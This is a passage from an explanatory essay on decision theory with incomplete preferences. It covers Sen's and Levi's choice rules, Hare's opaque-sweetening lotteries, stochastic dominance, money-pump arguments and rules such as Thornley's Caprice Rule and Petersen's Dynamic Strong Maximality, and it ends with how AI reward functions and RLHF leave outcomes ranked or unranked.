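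| Weight on matchsticks | Keep everything | Gain four matchsticks, lose two marbles | Gain four marbles, lose two matchsticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Each trade scores below zero at some weight, so neither beats keeping everything, and Sen's rule allows all three options. But the scores of the two trades add up to 2 at every weight, so at least one of them is always 1 or more. Keeping everything therefore never comes first, and Levi's rule allows only the trades.

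Lederman finds this implausible, because Levi's rule lets Mira keep her collection when only one of the trades is available, whichever it is, but not when both are. Kretz and Puppe's condition likewise ruled out the small park in Ann and Ben's case, because it was nobody's first choice.

Which rule is better depends on why the options are unranked. If Broome is right and the correct weight is merely vague, then however it is made precise, at least one trade is better than keeping everything. Keeping everything is then definitely not the best option, and Levi's rule correctly excludes it. Levi had in mind people who are uncertain which way of valuing things is correct. If the gaps are real, there is no correct weight to be uncertain about, and the fact that keeping everything never comes first matters much less.

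The rules also disagree in population ethics. In Thornley's example, one life at level 5 and three lives at level 2 are unranked when the critical range is 0 to 4. A third option, two lives at level 2.6, is unranked against both. At any critical level c in that range, the two lives score 5.2 − 2c, which is below the higher of the other two scores, 5 − c and 6 − 3c. Sen's rule allows someone to create the two lives, but Levi's does not.

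Levi's rule reintroduces many of the problems that the incomplete ranking avoided. Every choice it allows is the top choice of some complete ranking, and a complete ranking must violate at least one condition of any impossibility theorem that applies to it. When Ann and Ben divide 100 coins, and the only admissible rankings are their own, the rule allows only the two divisions in which one of them gets everything, which are the ones a dictator would choose. Sen's rule also allows the other 99 divisions, but it doesn't favor an even split over a grossly uneven one. It can also permit a series of choices that ends badly.

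### A second criterion or a commitment

One could instead use a second criterion to choose among the maximal options. Anders Herlitz has studied such two-step models. For example, a health ministry might first discard any programme that is worse than another on health grounds, then adopt the cheapest of those left.

Suppose that programme y is better for health than programme z, and that programme x is unranked against both. Programme z costs one million, x costs two million and y costs three million. When all three are available, the ministry discards z because y is better, then adopts x, the cheaper of the remaining two. When only x and z are available, it adopts z because it is cheaper. Choosing x from the larger menu but not from the smaller one violates contraction consistency. The ministry's choices from pairs also form a cycle, since it picks z over x, x over y and y over z. The alphabetical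 rule that Ann and Ben considered is also a two-step rule and has the same fault.

The circle disappears if the second criterion never contradicts the first. But if the second criterion is also a complete and transitive ranking, it fills all the gaps, and the ministry is following a complete ranking. An impossibility theorem that requires completeness then applies to its choices. So such a two-step rule loses either some consistency between menus or one of the conditions that the gaps were meant to save.

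Chang would instead let the chooser settle the matter by making a commitment, which creates a new reason. *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017) distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts outside the chooser's will, such as lawyers' higher pay, from will-based reasons, which come from the commitment itself. Unlike a promise, a commitment doesn't need anyone else's acceptance. Chang thinks it would be irrational to choose between careers that are on a par by flipping a coin.

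One worry is that people could justify anything by committing themselves to it. Chang answers that will-based reasons apply only when given reasons are on a par, so committing to a clearly worse job cannot give someone most reason to take it.

Committing oneself to an option suits a choice about one's own life, where it is unobjectionable for the chooser to be a dictator. It helps a society much less, because Ann's commitment to x gives Ben no reason to accept x. In population ethics, a government that consistently commits itself to quality over numbers in effect adopts a high critical level. Its choices then have the implications of that level, including the Sadistic Conclusion.

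### Hare's two lotteries

Risk creates a problem even with only two options. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers someone whose preferences follow the small-improvement pattern. A and B are unranked, and so are A+ and B, and A and B+, where the plus marks a slightly better version. A fair coin decides the outcome of each of two lotteries.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | A | B |
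| Lottery 2 | B+ | A+ |

In Hare's version, a coin toss decides which of two opaque boxes holds A and which holds B, and the right-hand box also contains a dollar. Taking the left-hand box amounts to lottery 1, and taking the right-hand box to lottery 2.

Suppose there are two admissible utility functions, and that the improvement adds 1 on both.

| | A | A+ | B | B+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
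| Second function | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

If the coin lands heads, the first function assigns 10 to A from lottery 1 and 1 to B+ from lottery 2, while the second assigns them 0 and 11. If it lands tails, the order is reversed on each function, so the prizes are unranked in either case. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. On both functions, this is 5 for lottery 1 and 6 for lottery 2.

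Hare sees powerful arguments on both sides, which *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, by Bales, Cohen and Handfield, sets out. One argument for lottery 2 is that the dollar counts in favour of the right-hand box, and the chooser knows of nothing in favour of the left. Another compares this choice with one where a single opaque box contains A or B, and she can take it with or without a dollar. There she must obviously take the dollar. Her chances of getting each prize are the same in the two cases, so she should take the dollar in both.

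On the other hand, she knows she would have no preference between the boxes if she could look inside them. It seems permissible to adopt the attitude she knows she would have with full information, and to take either box.

Hare developed two competing theories for this problem. Prospectism, which he favours, permits an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one way of completing one's preferences. This is close to Levi's rule applied to lotteries, and it requires choosing lottery 2. Deferentialism lets the chooser use a different completion for each way the coin might land. If she uses the first function for heads and the second for tails, lottery 1 scores 10 and lottery 2 scores 1 however the coin lands, so she may choose lottery 1.

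### Judging state by state

Bales and colleagues defend Competitiveness, the principle that one may choose an option if, in every state, its result is no worse than that of any alternative. The principle assumes that the choice doesn't affect how likely each state is. Without that assumption, someone who hears an air-raid siren could reason that she will either die or survive, and that in both cases she would rather not have spent the time in a shelter. In Hare's case the choice doesn't affect the coin, so Competitiveness allows lottery 1 and implies that prospectism is false.

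They also attack the argument that, in a choice between two boxes, nothing counts in favour of the left-hand one. Suppose your house has burnt down and a charity offers you one of two boxes, one containing a voucher for a suit shop and the other a voucher for a casual clothes shop.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand box | suit voucher, a suit and a dollar | casual voucher and a dollar |
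| Left-hand box | casual voucher and a suit | suit voucher |

You should take the left-hand box, because you would much prefer casual clothes and one suit to any other result. But the chance of each voucher and the chance of a suit are reasons for taking either box, and only the right-hand box is certain to contain a dollar, so counting the parts of the prizes as separate reasons gives the wrong answer. This is a good objection to Hare's first argument, but it doesn't affect his second, because the two boxes don't offer the same chances of similar prizes.

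Bales and colleagues also complain that prospectism requires taking the dollar in Hare's case only when the odds are exactly even. If a die decides, so that the right-hand box contains A with probability one sixth and B otherwise, prospectism allows either box. But in the single-box case the dollar is worth taking whatever the odds. If the admissible functions are limited, however, prospectism can also require taking the dollar in the two-box case when the odds are slightly uneven. On both functions above, the right-hand box has the higher expected utility as long as the probability that it contains A is between 45% and 55%.

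Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, argues that people care about expected value only because they care about value. Suppose you can give money to a free-meals programme or a school arts programme, and the results would be on a par. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but you can't remember which is which. If you drive east, you can also give a traveller with a heavy suitcase a lift. Every admissible value function gives driving east a higher expected value. But you know that, wherever the offices are, the result of driving east will be no better than that of driving west. Schoenfield therefore thinks you may drive either way, and that a theory requiring you to drive east has an "expected-value fetish".

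She concedes that many people feel they should help the traveller. She suggests that driving west might reveal a bad character without being wrong, or that people are relying on a habit that works well in cases where one option may turn out to be better.

She also thinks the problem remains if the ranking of the two results is merely vague, because you would still be certain that neither was definitely better. That seems wrong. Every sharpening of "better" ranks the two programmes, so driving east is an ordinary gamble with a favourable average. Hare's problem is therefore hard only for people who believe that rankings have real gaps.

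### Judging by the odds of each prize

Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, argues that we should compare lotteries by stochastic dominance even when some prizes are unranked. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every prize, it offers at least as high a probability of getting something at least as good, and for some prize a higher probability. Lottery 2 dominates lottery 1 because it offers even chances of A+ and B+ instead of even chances of A and B. Lederman notes that this also answers the charge of a fetish, because the comparison doesn't use expected value.

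Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend the same verdict and reject the appeal to full information. Suppose one lottery gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. You know that you will prefer one lottery to the other once you see the coin, but you should be indifferent between them now. So it isn't always right to adopt the attitude you would have with full information. Those who rely on the argument have to explain why it is right when that attitude is a lack of preference.

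They reply to Schoenfield by appealing to what people care about. Suppose A is a career as a lawyer, B is a career as a poet, and the improvement is an extra dollar of salary. Both lotteries offer the same chances of a fulfilling career and of a well-paid one, but lottery 2 pays a dollar more. Someone who cares about money and fulfilment has a reason to prefer lottery 2 and none to prefer lottery 1. Only someone who cares about the overall ranking of the two careers for its own sake would ignore the extra dollar.

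They also offer a proof, which assumes that preferences are transitive and that if two lotteries give the same prize in some state, that state can be ignored in comparing them. It also assumes that if one prize is at least as good as another in every way, you don't care which side of a fair coin gives you which. An apple and an orange may be unranked, but both are better than poison in every way, so this assumption applies to a coin flip between either fruit and poison. The proof uses four lotteries over three equally likely states.

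| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | apple | orange | poison |
| Second | poison | orange | apple |
| Third | orange | poison | apple |
| Fourth | orange | apple | poison |

Each lottery differs from the next only by a swap of poison and a fruit, so you should be indifferent between neighbours, and by transitivity between the first and the fourth. Those two lotteries give the same prize in state 3, so ignoring that state, you should be indifferent between getting an apple on heads and an orange on tails, and getting the reverse. In Hare's case, you should likewise be indifferent between lottery 1 and a lottery that gives B on heads and A on tails. But lottery 2 is better than that lottery in both states, so it is better than lottery 1.

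A defender of Competitiveness has to reject one of the assumptions, and deferentialism shows the kind of problem this can create. Lederman points out that it allows Mira to refuse a coin toss that would win her 100 matchsticks on heads and lose her one on tails. She could evaluate heads with a function that gives matchsticks almost no weight, and tails with one that gives them almost all the weight. It is hard to accept that she may refuse, since only matchsticks are at stake and she wants more of them.

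Competitiveness also causes problems on its own. In one lottery, Mira loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails. In another, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. If she values each kind of object steadily and is neutral about risk, the first lottery is worth nothing to her and the second is worth one marble, so she should prefer the second. Yet whichever way the coin lands, the two results are plausibly unranked, so Competitiveness allows her to take the first.

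A stronger principle, which Bales and colleagues also find plausible, requires choosing an option if it is no worse than its alternatives in any state and better in some. Francis and Gustafsson show that principles of this kind produce cycles.

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | A+ | B | A |
| M | A | A+ | B |
| N | B | A | A+ |

L is better than M in state 1 and unranked against it in the other states, so the principle ranks L above M. It ranks M above N and N above L by the same reasoning, although all three offer the same chances of the same prizes.

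Judging by the odds has an awkward result too. If every prize in M is improved by less than the difference between A and A+, M offers better odds than L, so prospectism requires choosing M over L. But M is still worse than L in state 1 and better in no state. Doody (2019), in *Parity, prospects, and predominance*, objects to prospectism because it sometimes requires an option that can't turn out better and might turn out worse. *Hard Choices Made Harder* builds on Hare's puzzle to prove that no decision theory for incomplete preferences can satisfy a handful of plausible constraints. Giving up completeness to avoid some impossibility theorems therefore leads to others.

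Judging by the odds still seems the better of the two. The objection to M assumes that it matters which state gives which prize, but the states are only the results of a random draw that nobody cares about.

### When the odds do not settle the matter

Stochastic dominance can't solve Lederman's main puzzle. In his Hard Game, Mira gets the first of her two trades if a coin lands heads and the second if it lands tails. On average she gains one matchstick and one marble. But she doesn't prefer either trade to what she has, so it is unclear why she should prefer a coin toss between them.

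Two assumptions imply that Mira should. The first is that when a lottery's prizes are all of one kind, she values it at its average prize. The second, known as Independence, is that if she replaces part of a lottery with something she likes equally well, she likes the whole lottery equally well.

1. Roll a four-sided die that makes her win four matchsticks, lose four matchsticks, win four marbles or lose four marbles. By the two assumptions, she likes this exactly as much as keeping what she has.
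2. Give her four marbles whenever she loses matchsticks, and four matchsticks whenever she loses marbles. The game is now better than keeping what she has.
3. Two of its four results give her four marbles, with a loss of either four matchsticks or none. On average that is the trade of two matchsticks for four marbles. The other two results average out to the other trade.
4. The improved die roll is therefore as good as the Hard Game, so she should prefer the Hard Game to keeping what she has.

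This contradicts a principle Lederman calls Negative Dominance. Under this principle, someone who cares only about the prizes should not prefer one lottery to another unless she prefers some prize in the first to some prize in the second. He finds it baffling that someone with no taste for coin tosses would prefer the Hard Game. He develops a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance but gives up Independence. On this theory, Mira values a lottery at its average only if all its prizes are ranked against one another. Lederman is not sure the theory is right.

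Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. They compare a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to a coin toss between a job that pays $100,000 with 55 days and one that pays $200,000 with five. You may be unable to rank the first job against either of the others, but the coin toss offers less money and less holiday on average. If each extra dollar and each extra day off is always worth the same to you, it is hard to see why you shouldn't prefer the first job to the coin toss.

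The case against Negative Dominance is stronger when the gaps in the ranking come from conflicts between people. Suppose a policy would give Ann four units and take two from Ben if a coin lands heads, and do the reverse if it lands tails. If both are risk-neutral, both want the policy, although neither outcome is unanimously preferred to doing nothing. Lederman accepts that such arguments have some appeal when the conflict is between people, but denies that they carry over to values within one life, because achievement and happiness have no interests.

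The answer for lotteries also affects the choice between Sen's rule and Levi's. If Mira must prefer the Hard Game, Sen's rule lets her keep her collection when both trades are available, yet she must give it up for a coin toss between the two trades. Levi's rule avoids this odd result because it forbids her to keep her collection when both trades are available.

Critical-range views face the same choice. A coin toss between one life at level 5 and three lives at level 2 has an expected score of 5.5 − 2c, while two lives at level 2.6 score 5.2 − 2c. The coin toss scores higher at every critical level c, so someone who ranks risky options by expected score must prefer it, though neither of its possible results is better than the two lives. If she also follows Sen's rule, she may create the two lives when all three populations are available, but not when the only alternative is the coin toss.

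## Can incomplete preferences lead an agent, step by step, to a worse result?

Sen's rule applies to one menu at a time, so an agent can follow it at every step and still end up with something worse than it started with. Philosophers call this a dynamic choice problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), such a problem arises when each choice in a series seems to serve a person's concerns but the series as a whole does not.

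### Two pumps from one ranking

In Ann and Ben's ranking, y is better than z and x is unranked against both. A single agent that has this ranking and moves freely between unranked options may trade y for x and then x for z. If z is just y with a dollar missing, the two trades have cost the agent a dollar and gained it nothing. A series of choices like this is called a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls this one the Single-Souring Money Pump, because z is a soured version of y.

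The agent could protect itself by swapping only for something better. It would then refuse x and keep y. But in the sweetening pump, the agent holds z and can reach y, an improved version of z, only by swapping z for x and then x for y. It refuses x because x is not better than z, so it never gets the chance to take y.

Critical-range views produce the same pattern. Let x be having no child, y having a child at level 3, and z having a child at level 1, with both levels in the neutral range. A couple may decide against having the child at level 3, and a year later have one at level 1. Each decision is permissible, but having the child at level 3 would have been better. Broome's student made the same kind of mistake when he passed up the safe journey and then took the dangerous one.

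### Looking ahead

An agent that looks only one step ahead can avoid one of the two pumps but not both. An agent that knows which offers are coming has several other ways to choose.

An agent with incomplete preferences can choose naively, comparing all the routes open to it, taking the first step of an acceptable one, and then planning afresh from wherever it is. It can also reason by backward induction, working out what it would do at the last choice and using that to settle each earlier one. Gaps in the ranking complicate this, because the agent may be unable to predict which of two unranked options it will take. A cautious agent then avoids any step that might lead to something worse than the alternative and can't lead to anything better. A resolute agent picks a plan whose result no other plan beats, and sticks to it.

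| Way of choosing | Holds y, can swap to x and then z | Holds z, can swap to x and then y |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, taking anything that isn't worse | may end with z | may end with z |
| One step at a time, swapping only for something better | keeps y | keeps z |
| Naive choice with Sen's rule | may end with z | ends with x or y |
| Backward induction with caution | keeps y | ends with x or y |
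| Resolute choice | ends with x or y | ends with x or y |

Naive choice fails in the souring pump because the agent stops considering y once it has x. It then compares only x and z, and prefers neither to the other.

### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

The souring pump is a poor way for a trader to make money, because the agent can swap x for y and then refuse z. Even so, Gustafsson thinks an agent who accepts both swaps has been irrational, because it has knowingly paid for something it could have kept for free.

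He argues that at least one of the two choices must then be irrational. It can't be the second, because y is no longer available and x is not better than z. Keeping x because of the lost y would be a sunk cost fallacy. So the mistake was giving up y for x. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so giving up y was a mistake even if the agent would have kept x, and rational agents must therefore be cautious.

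But a cautious agent can be forced to lose money. Suppose that the agent holds y and can't rank x against y, even if either one loses a dollar or two. A trader makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | y, less one dollar | goes to offer 2 |
| 2 | y, less two dollars | goes to offer 3 |
| 3 | x | goes to offer 4 |
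| 4 | x, less one dollar | keeps y |

The agent reasons backwards. At offer 4 the two results are unranked, so it might take either. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it with x less a dollar and can't lead to anything better than x. Being cautious, it would accept x. At offer 2 it chooses between y less two dollars and x, which are also unranked, so it might take either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore lead to y less two dollars and can't lead to anything better than y less one dollar. So the agent accepts offer 1 and loses a dollar, although it could have kept y by refusing every offer.

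Gustafsson calls this the Precaution Money Pump and concludes that rational preferences are complete. He holds this even though nobody is likely to meet such a trader, because he assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they force an agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation.

### Whether options already lost still count

The agent can refuse all four offers without ever taking something it ranks lower. It pays only because it cannot rule out accepting offer 4. If it knew it would refuse that offer, it would seem to have no reason to pay at the start.

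Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain to follow some tie-breaking rule. He says that his argument for caution does not depend on what the agent expects to do. The argument would fail if it were irrational for the agent to break its rule, but then what it is rational to choose would depend on something other than the options still available. Gustafsson assumes that only those options matter. He calls this premise decision-tree separability.

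In *there are no coherence theorems*, Thornley rejects this argument. He points out that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions and says that a crucial one is probably false. He thinks capable agents could adopt a policy of never choosing anything they rank below an option they have turned down. An agent that has swapped y for x would then refuse z.

Here the agent uses its memory of y only to choose between x and z, which it does not rank. In the usual sunk-cost mistake, by contrast, people choose the worse of their remaining options because of what they have already lost. An agent with cyclic preferences cannot avoid a loss so easily. If it prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, sticking to a plan can require it to take something it likes less than another option still on offer. Thornley's policy never requires this, so incomplete preferences do not force an agent into a loss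 unless it must ignore the past.

The policy makes permissible choices depend on history, which matters more in ethics than in personal taste. It forbids the couple who passed up a child at level 3 from having one at level 1, but allows this for another couple who never had the earlier chance, even though both would be adding the same life to the same world. A government would also have to keep track of everything its predecessors turned down.

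### The Caprice Rule and Dynamic Strong Maximality

Thornley later proposed a more general policy, the Caprice Rule, named after Brian Weatherson's rule for agents with several probability functions. An agent that follows it represents its incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions. The agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence has a result at least as good on every function and better on at least one, then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. In both pumps the rule excludes z and allows x or y. In the sweetening pump the agent has to make the first swap.

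Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) builds on Bradley's Strong Maximality, under which an agent eliminates any option that is worse than another, and then any option it considers equal to an eliminated one. If the ranking is transitive, this allows exactly the options that Sen's rule allows. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this condition to the plans still open at each step. It breaks deadlocks by letting the agent follow any plan that passes and that no other acceptable plan beat at an earlier step. If the agent has given up y for x, both x and z pass the test on what remains, but y beat z earlier, so it keeps x.

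Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to take a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. He proves the following results for agents whose preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning they contain no cycle with a "better than" step.

- An agent that looks only one step ahead and applies Strong Maximality is unexploitable if it faces no risk, because a forced loss would require such a cycle.
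- An agent that uses naive choice with Dynamic Strong Maximality is opportunistic. Without risk, it can reach every result that was acceptable at the start and no others.
- The same holds under risk if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- Backward induction with Dynamic Strong Maximality doesn't need that restriction, so it also covers puzzles in which someone predicts the agent's plans. With Strong Maximality alone, backward induction can miss a sure gain.

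A resolute agent needs no such proof, since it never carries out a plan that it ranked below another at the start.

These results don't contradict Gustafsson's. His agent loses a dollar because it is cautious, and Petersen's rule doesn't require caution. The rule also violates decision-tree separability, since it sometimes uses options that are no longer available to decide between those that remain. Petersen shows that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses, which refutes the claim that capable agents need complete preferences to do so. He doesn't show that it is rational to choose on the basis of past options, and Gustafsson would still deny that it is.

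### Why an agent might complete its own preferences

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with gaps in its preferences might do better without them, even if it can avoid losses with them. Wentworth had earlier argued the opposite, that a committee whose members each have a veto can have incomplete preferences without wasting anything.

Their example is a shared pizza with the same pattern as Ann and Ben's case, where anchovy is x, pepperoni is y and mushroom is z. The pair swaps one option for another only if both members prefer the new one. Ben vetoes any swap from z to x, and Ann vetoes any swap from x to y, so they can be stuck with z although both prefer y. Ben could agree to stop vetoing the swap from z to x if Ann stops vetoing the swap from x to y. The pair would then rank y over x over z, with no gaps.

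This bargain doesn't always help both of them. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that they start with z and receive a single offer of x, and a three-in-four chance that they start with x and receive a single offer of y. As before, x is worth 10 to Ann and 2 to Ben, y is worth 8 to each, and z is worth 6 to Ann and 5 to Ben.

| Agreement | Chance of z | Chance of x | Chance of y | Ann's average | Ben's average |
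|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 9 | 2.75 |
| Both always give way | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Ben always gives way, Ann one time in three | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 9.5 | 3.5 |

If both always give way, Ann loses, because x becomes less likely. Wentworth and Lorell propose drawing lots to decide who gives way, with odds that keep the chance of x the same. The agreement then only shifts some probability from z to y, which benefits both.

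They call preferences strongly incomplete if one option is unranked against two others, one of which is better than the other. They argue that a system with such preferences can always gain by completing them at random in this way. If the preferences lack this pattern, one can treat every gap as a tie and describe them with a single utility function. They conclude that only preferences without this pattern are stable.

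This argument is convincing as an account of two people bargaining, provided that Ann and Ben expect the same offers. Wentworth and Lorell admit that people with different beliefs might not find odds that suit them both. It is less clear that the argument applies to a single agent with incomplete preferences.

Thornley replied that the gain comes from abandoning a bad choice rule. An agent that accepts only swaps for something better does lose out, but one that follows the Caprice Rule already avoids z whenever it knows it can reach y. The example with lots supports him. If the agent could consider randomised plans before it knew its starting point, it would reject the plan of always refusing to swap, because the plan in the last row is better on both sets of numbers. It could make the same gain without changing its preferences.

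If the agent doesn't foresee the offers, it doesn't know that it is missing anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. The argument therefore works best when something with foresight shapes an agent that has none. Wentworth and Lorell mention this case, with a designer, evolution or a training process supplying the foresight.

Even then, the designer has to know which offers are likely. Thornley imagines an agent choosing between two unranked options, a and b. In one situation, choosing b would later let it take an improved a. In another, choosing a would later let it take an improved b. If the two situations are equally likely and the agent chooses a with probability p, its chance of missing an improvement is ½p + ½(1 − p), which is always one half. Making it always prefer a, or always prefer b, would not reduce that chance.

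Wentworth objected that agents with foresight often don't know which offers will come, and that small, fully known series of choices are poor models of the world. Thornley answered that the agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose it holds z and can take x now, which it might later be able to swap for y. If it would make that swap, taking x is a lottery between x and y. On Ann's numbers the lottery is always better than z, but on Ben's it is better only if the chance of y is above one half. If the chance is lower, the agent may keep z.

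The agent arguably still wastes an opportunity, since taking x can't turn out worse than z and might turn out better. But Francis and Gustafsson showed that a principle forbidding this also produces cycles among lotteries, and Thornley rejects it for that reason. Whether incomplete preferences are wasteful under risk therefore depends on whether lotteries should be judged state by state, which is disputed.

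### Acting as if the ranking were complete

The rules that avoid the pumps raise another worry. Once the agent has given up y for x, it will refuse z, and someone who saw only that refusal might infer that it prefers x to z. As the agent turns down more options, its memory of them determines more of its choices, and it may come to act as if its ranking had no gaps. Petersen calls this trammelling. It matters most to people who want the gaps to last, such as those who hope to use them to make an AI system willing to be shut down.

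Thornley accepted that the Caprice Rule pushes an agent towards complete preferences, but added that the agent would have to face a very wide range of choices to get there, which might never happen. His rule also allows behaviour that a complete ranking can't easily explain. An agent that prefers y to z may swap x for z, swap back and then refuse to swap x for y. If its ranking were complete and it judged each offer by itself, the first two swaps would mean that x and z were equally good. Then y would be better than x, and the agent should have accepted it.

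This evidence disappears if the agent foresees all the offers, because it might then rank x first and not mind a detour through z. In a fully known series without risk, the agent ends with an option that no other beats. There is always some way to fill the gaps in a ranking that puts that option on top, so we can't tell from a single run that the agent's ranking has gaps.

Petersen replies that what the agent may choose beforehand matters, rather than what it ends up choosing. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay. Faced with the same choice tomorrow, it might walk to the water. Because plans specify what to do in every foreseen situation, whatever the agent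 later does was already part of a plan it could have chosen or rejected at the start.

Wentworth objects that this only moves the trammelling to the start. The agent picks a plan and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences, and for some purposes that behaviour is what matters. If someone wants an agent never to spend resources on getting x rather than y, an agent that does so fails that requirement even if it might have chosen to pursue y instead.

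His description fits a resolute agent, which sticks to the plan it picked, better than it fits an agent that uses naive choice with Dynamic Strong Maximality. According to Petersen's results, any plan that was acceptable to the second agent at the start stays acceptable for as long as it remains open. On its way to x, that agent may therefore still turn towards y, and only z is ruled out. The rule permits this turn but doesn't require it. Nor does it stop the agent from accepting a loss to stay on course, if x with that loss is still unranked against y. Petersen agrees that having several permissible options is not enough for the shutdown proposal, which adds further requirements.

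The distinction between what is permissible beforehand and what the agent does later is harder to apply when offers come as a surprise. Suppose the agent takes x in what it thinks is a final choice between x and y, and the trader then offers z, which is worse than y but not ranked against x. Petersen extends his rule so that the agent still can't take something worse than an option it knowingly passed up, which means it has to keep x. The agent never chose between plans that included z, so here its past choice does settle a comparison that its preferences leave open.

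Petersen proves that this happens only when new options appear. If the surprises only give the agent new chances to choose among options it already knew about, it stays as free as before to choose any acceptable one. Even with new options, if two options are unranked and no option is better than either, the agent's history never forces it to choose one over the other. In Ann and Ben's ranking, the agent therefore stays free to choose between x and y.

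Petersen derives a more general limit by sorting the options into classes, so that the agent can rank any two options in the same class and no two in different classes. The best option in each class then remains choosable, so there are at least as many choosable options as classes. Ann and Ben's ranking has two classes, one containing y and z and the other only x. But many incomplete rankings don't allow this sorting. Under imprecise exchange rates, a quiet life at (4, 1) is unranked against an eventful one at (10, 6), yet both are worse than an eventful life with happiness of 12. That better life would have to be in the same class as each of the other two, but those two can't be in the same class. Petersen's general limit therefore doesn't apply to such rankings, or to critical ranges, where improving one population enough also makes it better than a population it was unranked against.

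## What happens when an AI system's objective leaves outcomes unranked?

Petersen and Thornley designed rules for agents that already have gaps in their preferences. Most AI systems have no such gaps, because their designers give them an objective that assigns a number to every outcome. In reinforcement learning, for example, a reward function scores what the system does, and training adjusts the system to earn higher scores. Given any two numbers, either one is greater or they are equal, so a single reward function ranks every pair of outcomes, sometimes as ties, and leaves no gaps.

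Designers often produce a single score by adding up several aims. Wang describes path-planning software for self-driving cars that scores each candidate path by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress, keeping to the centre of the lane and energy use. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims these weights are the morally right ones.

### Unanimity among reward functions

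A system can leave outcomes unranked if it has several reward functions and ranks one outcome above another only when all the functions agree. Wang proposes such a "unanimity ensemble", in which each function gives the system's aims slightly different weights. These weights work like Sen's admissible weights, but they apply to a system's aims instead of people's welfare.

Wang's example is a choice between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Suppose Barcelona scores 4 for price and 8 for architecture, while Lisbon scores at least 8 for price and 4 for architecture. The table compares three designs.

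| Lisbon's score for price | One reward function with equal weights | Each aim compared separately | Unanimity, with a weight on architecture from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | equally good | unranked | unranked |
| 9 | Lisbon is better | unranked | unranked |
| 20 | Lisbon is better | unranked | Lisbon is better |

With one reward function, the slightest improvement to Lisbon breaks the tie. Pareto optimisation, which compares each aim separately, leaves the cities unranked however cheap Lisbon becomes. Wang points out that this method cannot even rank preventing the Holocaust above having a piece of cake. With the unanimity ensemble, the cities can remain unranked after a small improvement, as in the small improvement argument, but Lisbon ranks higher once its price score reaches 10.

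Wang claims that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot find any options incommensurable, and calls this the Identification Problem. He argues that Pareto optimisation cannot tell unranked options from equal ones either. Someone may be exactly indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, or may be unable to rank them. Neither bundle contains more of both fruits, so the method treats the two cases alike.

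This is a fair criticism of the first two designs in the table, but not of optimisation in general. The unanimity ensemble is a Pareto comparison that uses whole reward functions in place of the separate aims. Two options are equally good if every reward function gives them the same score, and unranked if one function scores the first option higher and another scores the second higher. The difficulty is finding the right set of reward functions.

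A system can learn a set of utility functions from a person's choices, at least in a simple case. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, simulated a person with two conflicting utility functions who could choose both of two options when each was better on one function. From 100 choices among 60 options, their program recovered both functions, up to changes of scale that don't affect the choices. They told the program in advance that there were two functions, and the simulated person always followed her rule, so the result shows only that such learning is possible.

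Real people are harder to learn from. Wang doubts that most could reliably tell an unranked pair from a tie or from a pair they know too little about. The simulated person never had to make that distinction, because the program inferred the conflict from the pattern of her choices. But reward functions can also disagree because they were trained on too little data, and the system must not mistake this disagreement for a real gap in the person's ranking. Wang has not tested his proposal, and he expects it to be slower and more expensive than using a single function.

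Wang's main reason for wanting AI systems to identify hard choices is that there may be no correct set of weights. Ethicists might all agree on which values a system should respect and also agree that several ways of balancing them are permissible. A system with one fixed balance would then give definite answers where the people it was meant to follow had none. Wang also thinks people would distrust an agent that never found a choice hard, as we would distrust Sartre's student if he had left his mother without hesitating. This second reason is weaker because, as Wang accepts, people have long relied on ordinary software that cannot identify hard choices.

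### Choices that training forces people to make

Developers of language models often fit a reward function to people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two answers and say which is better. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the standard method pools all the annotators and fits one reward function to their choices.

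Most of these methods use the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x) is the reward of answer x, the probability that an annotator chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

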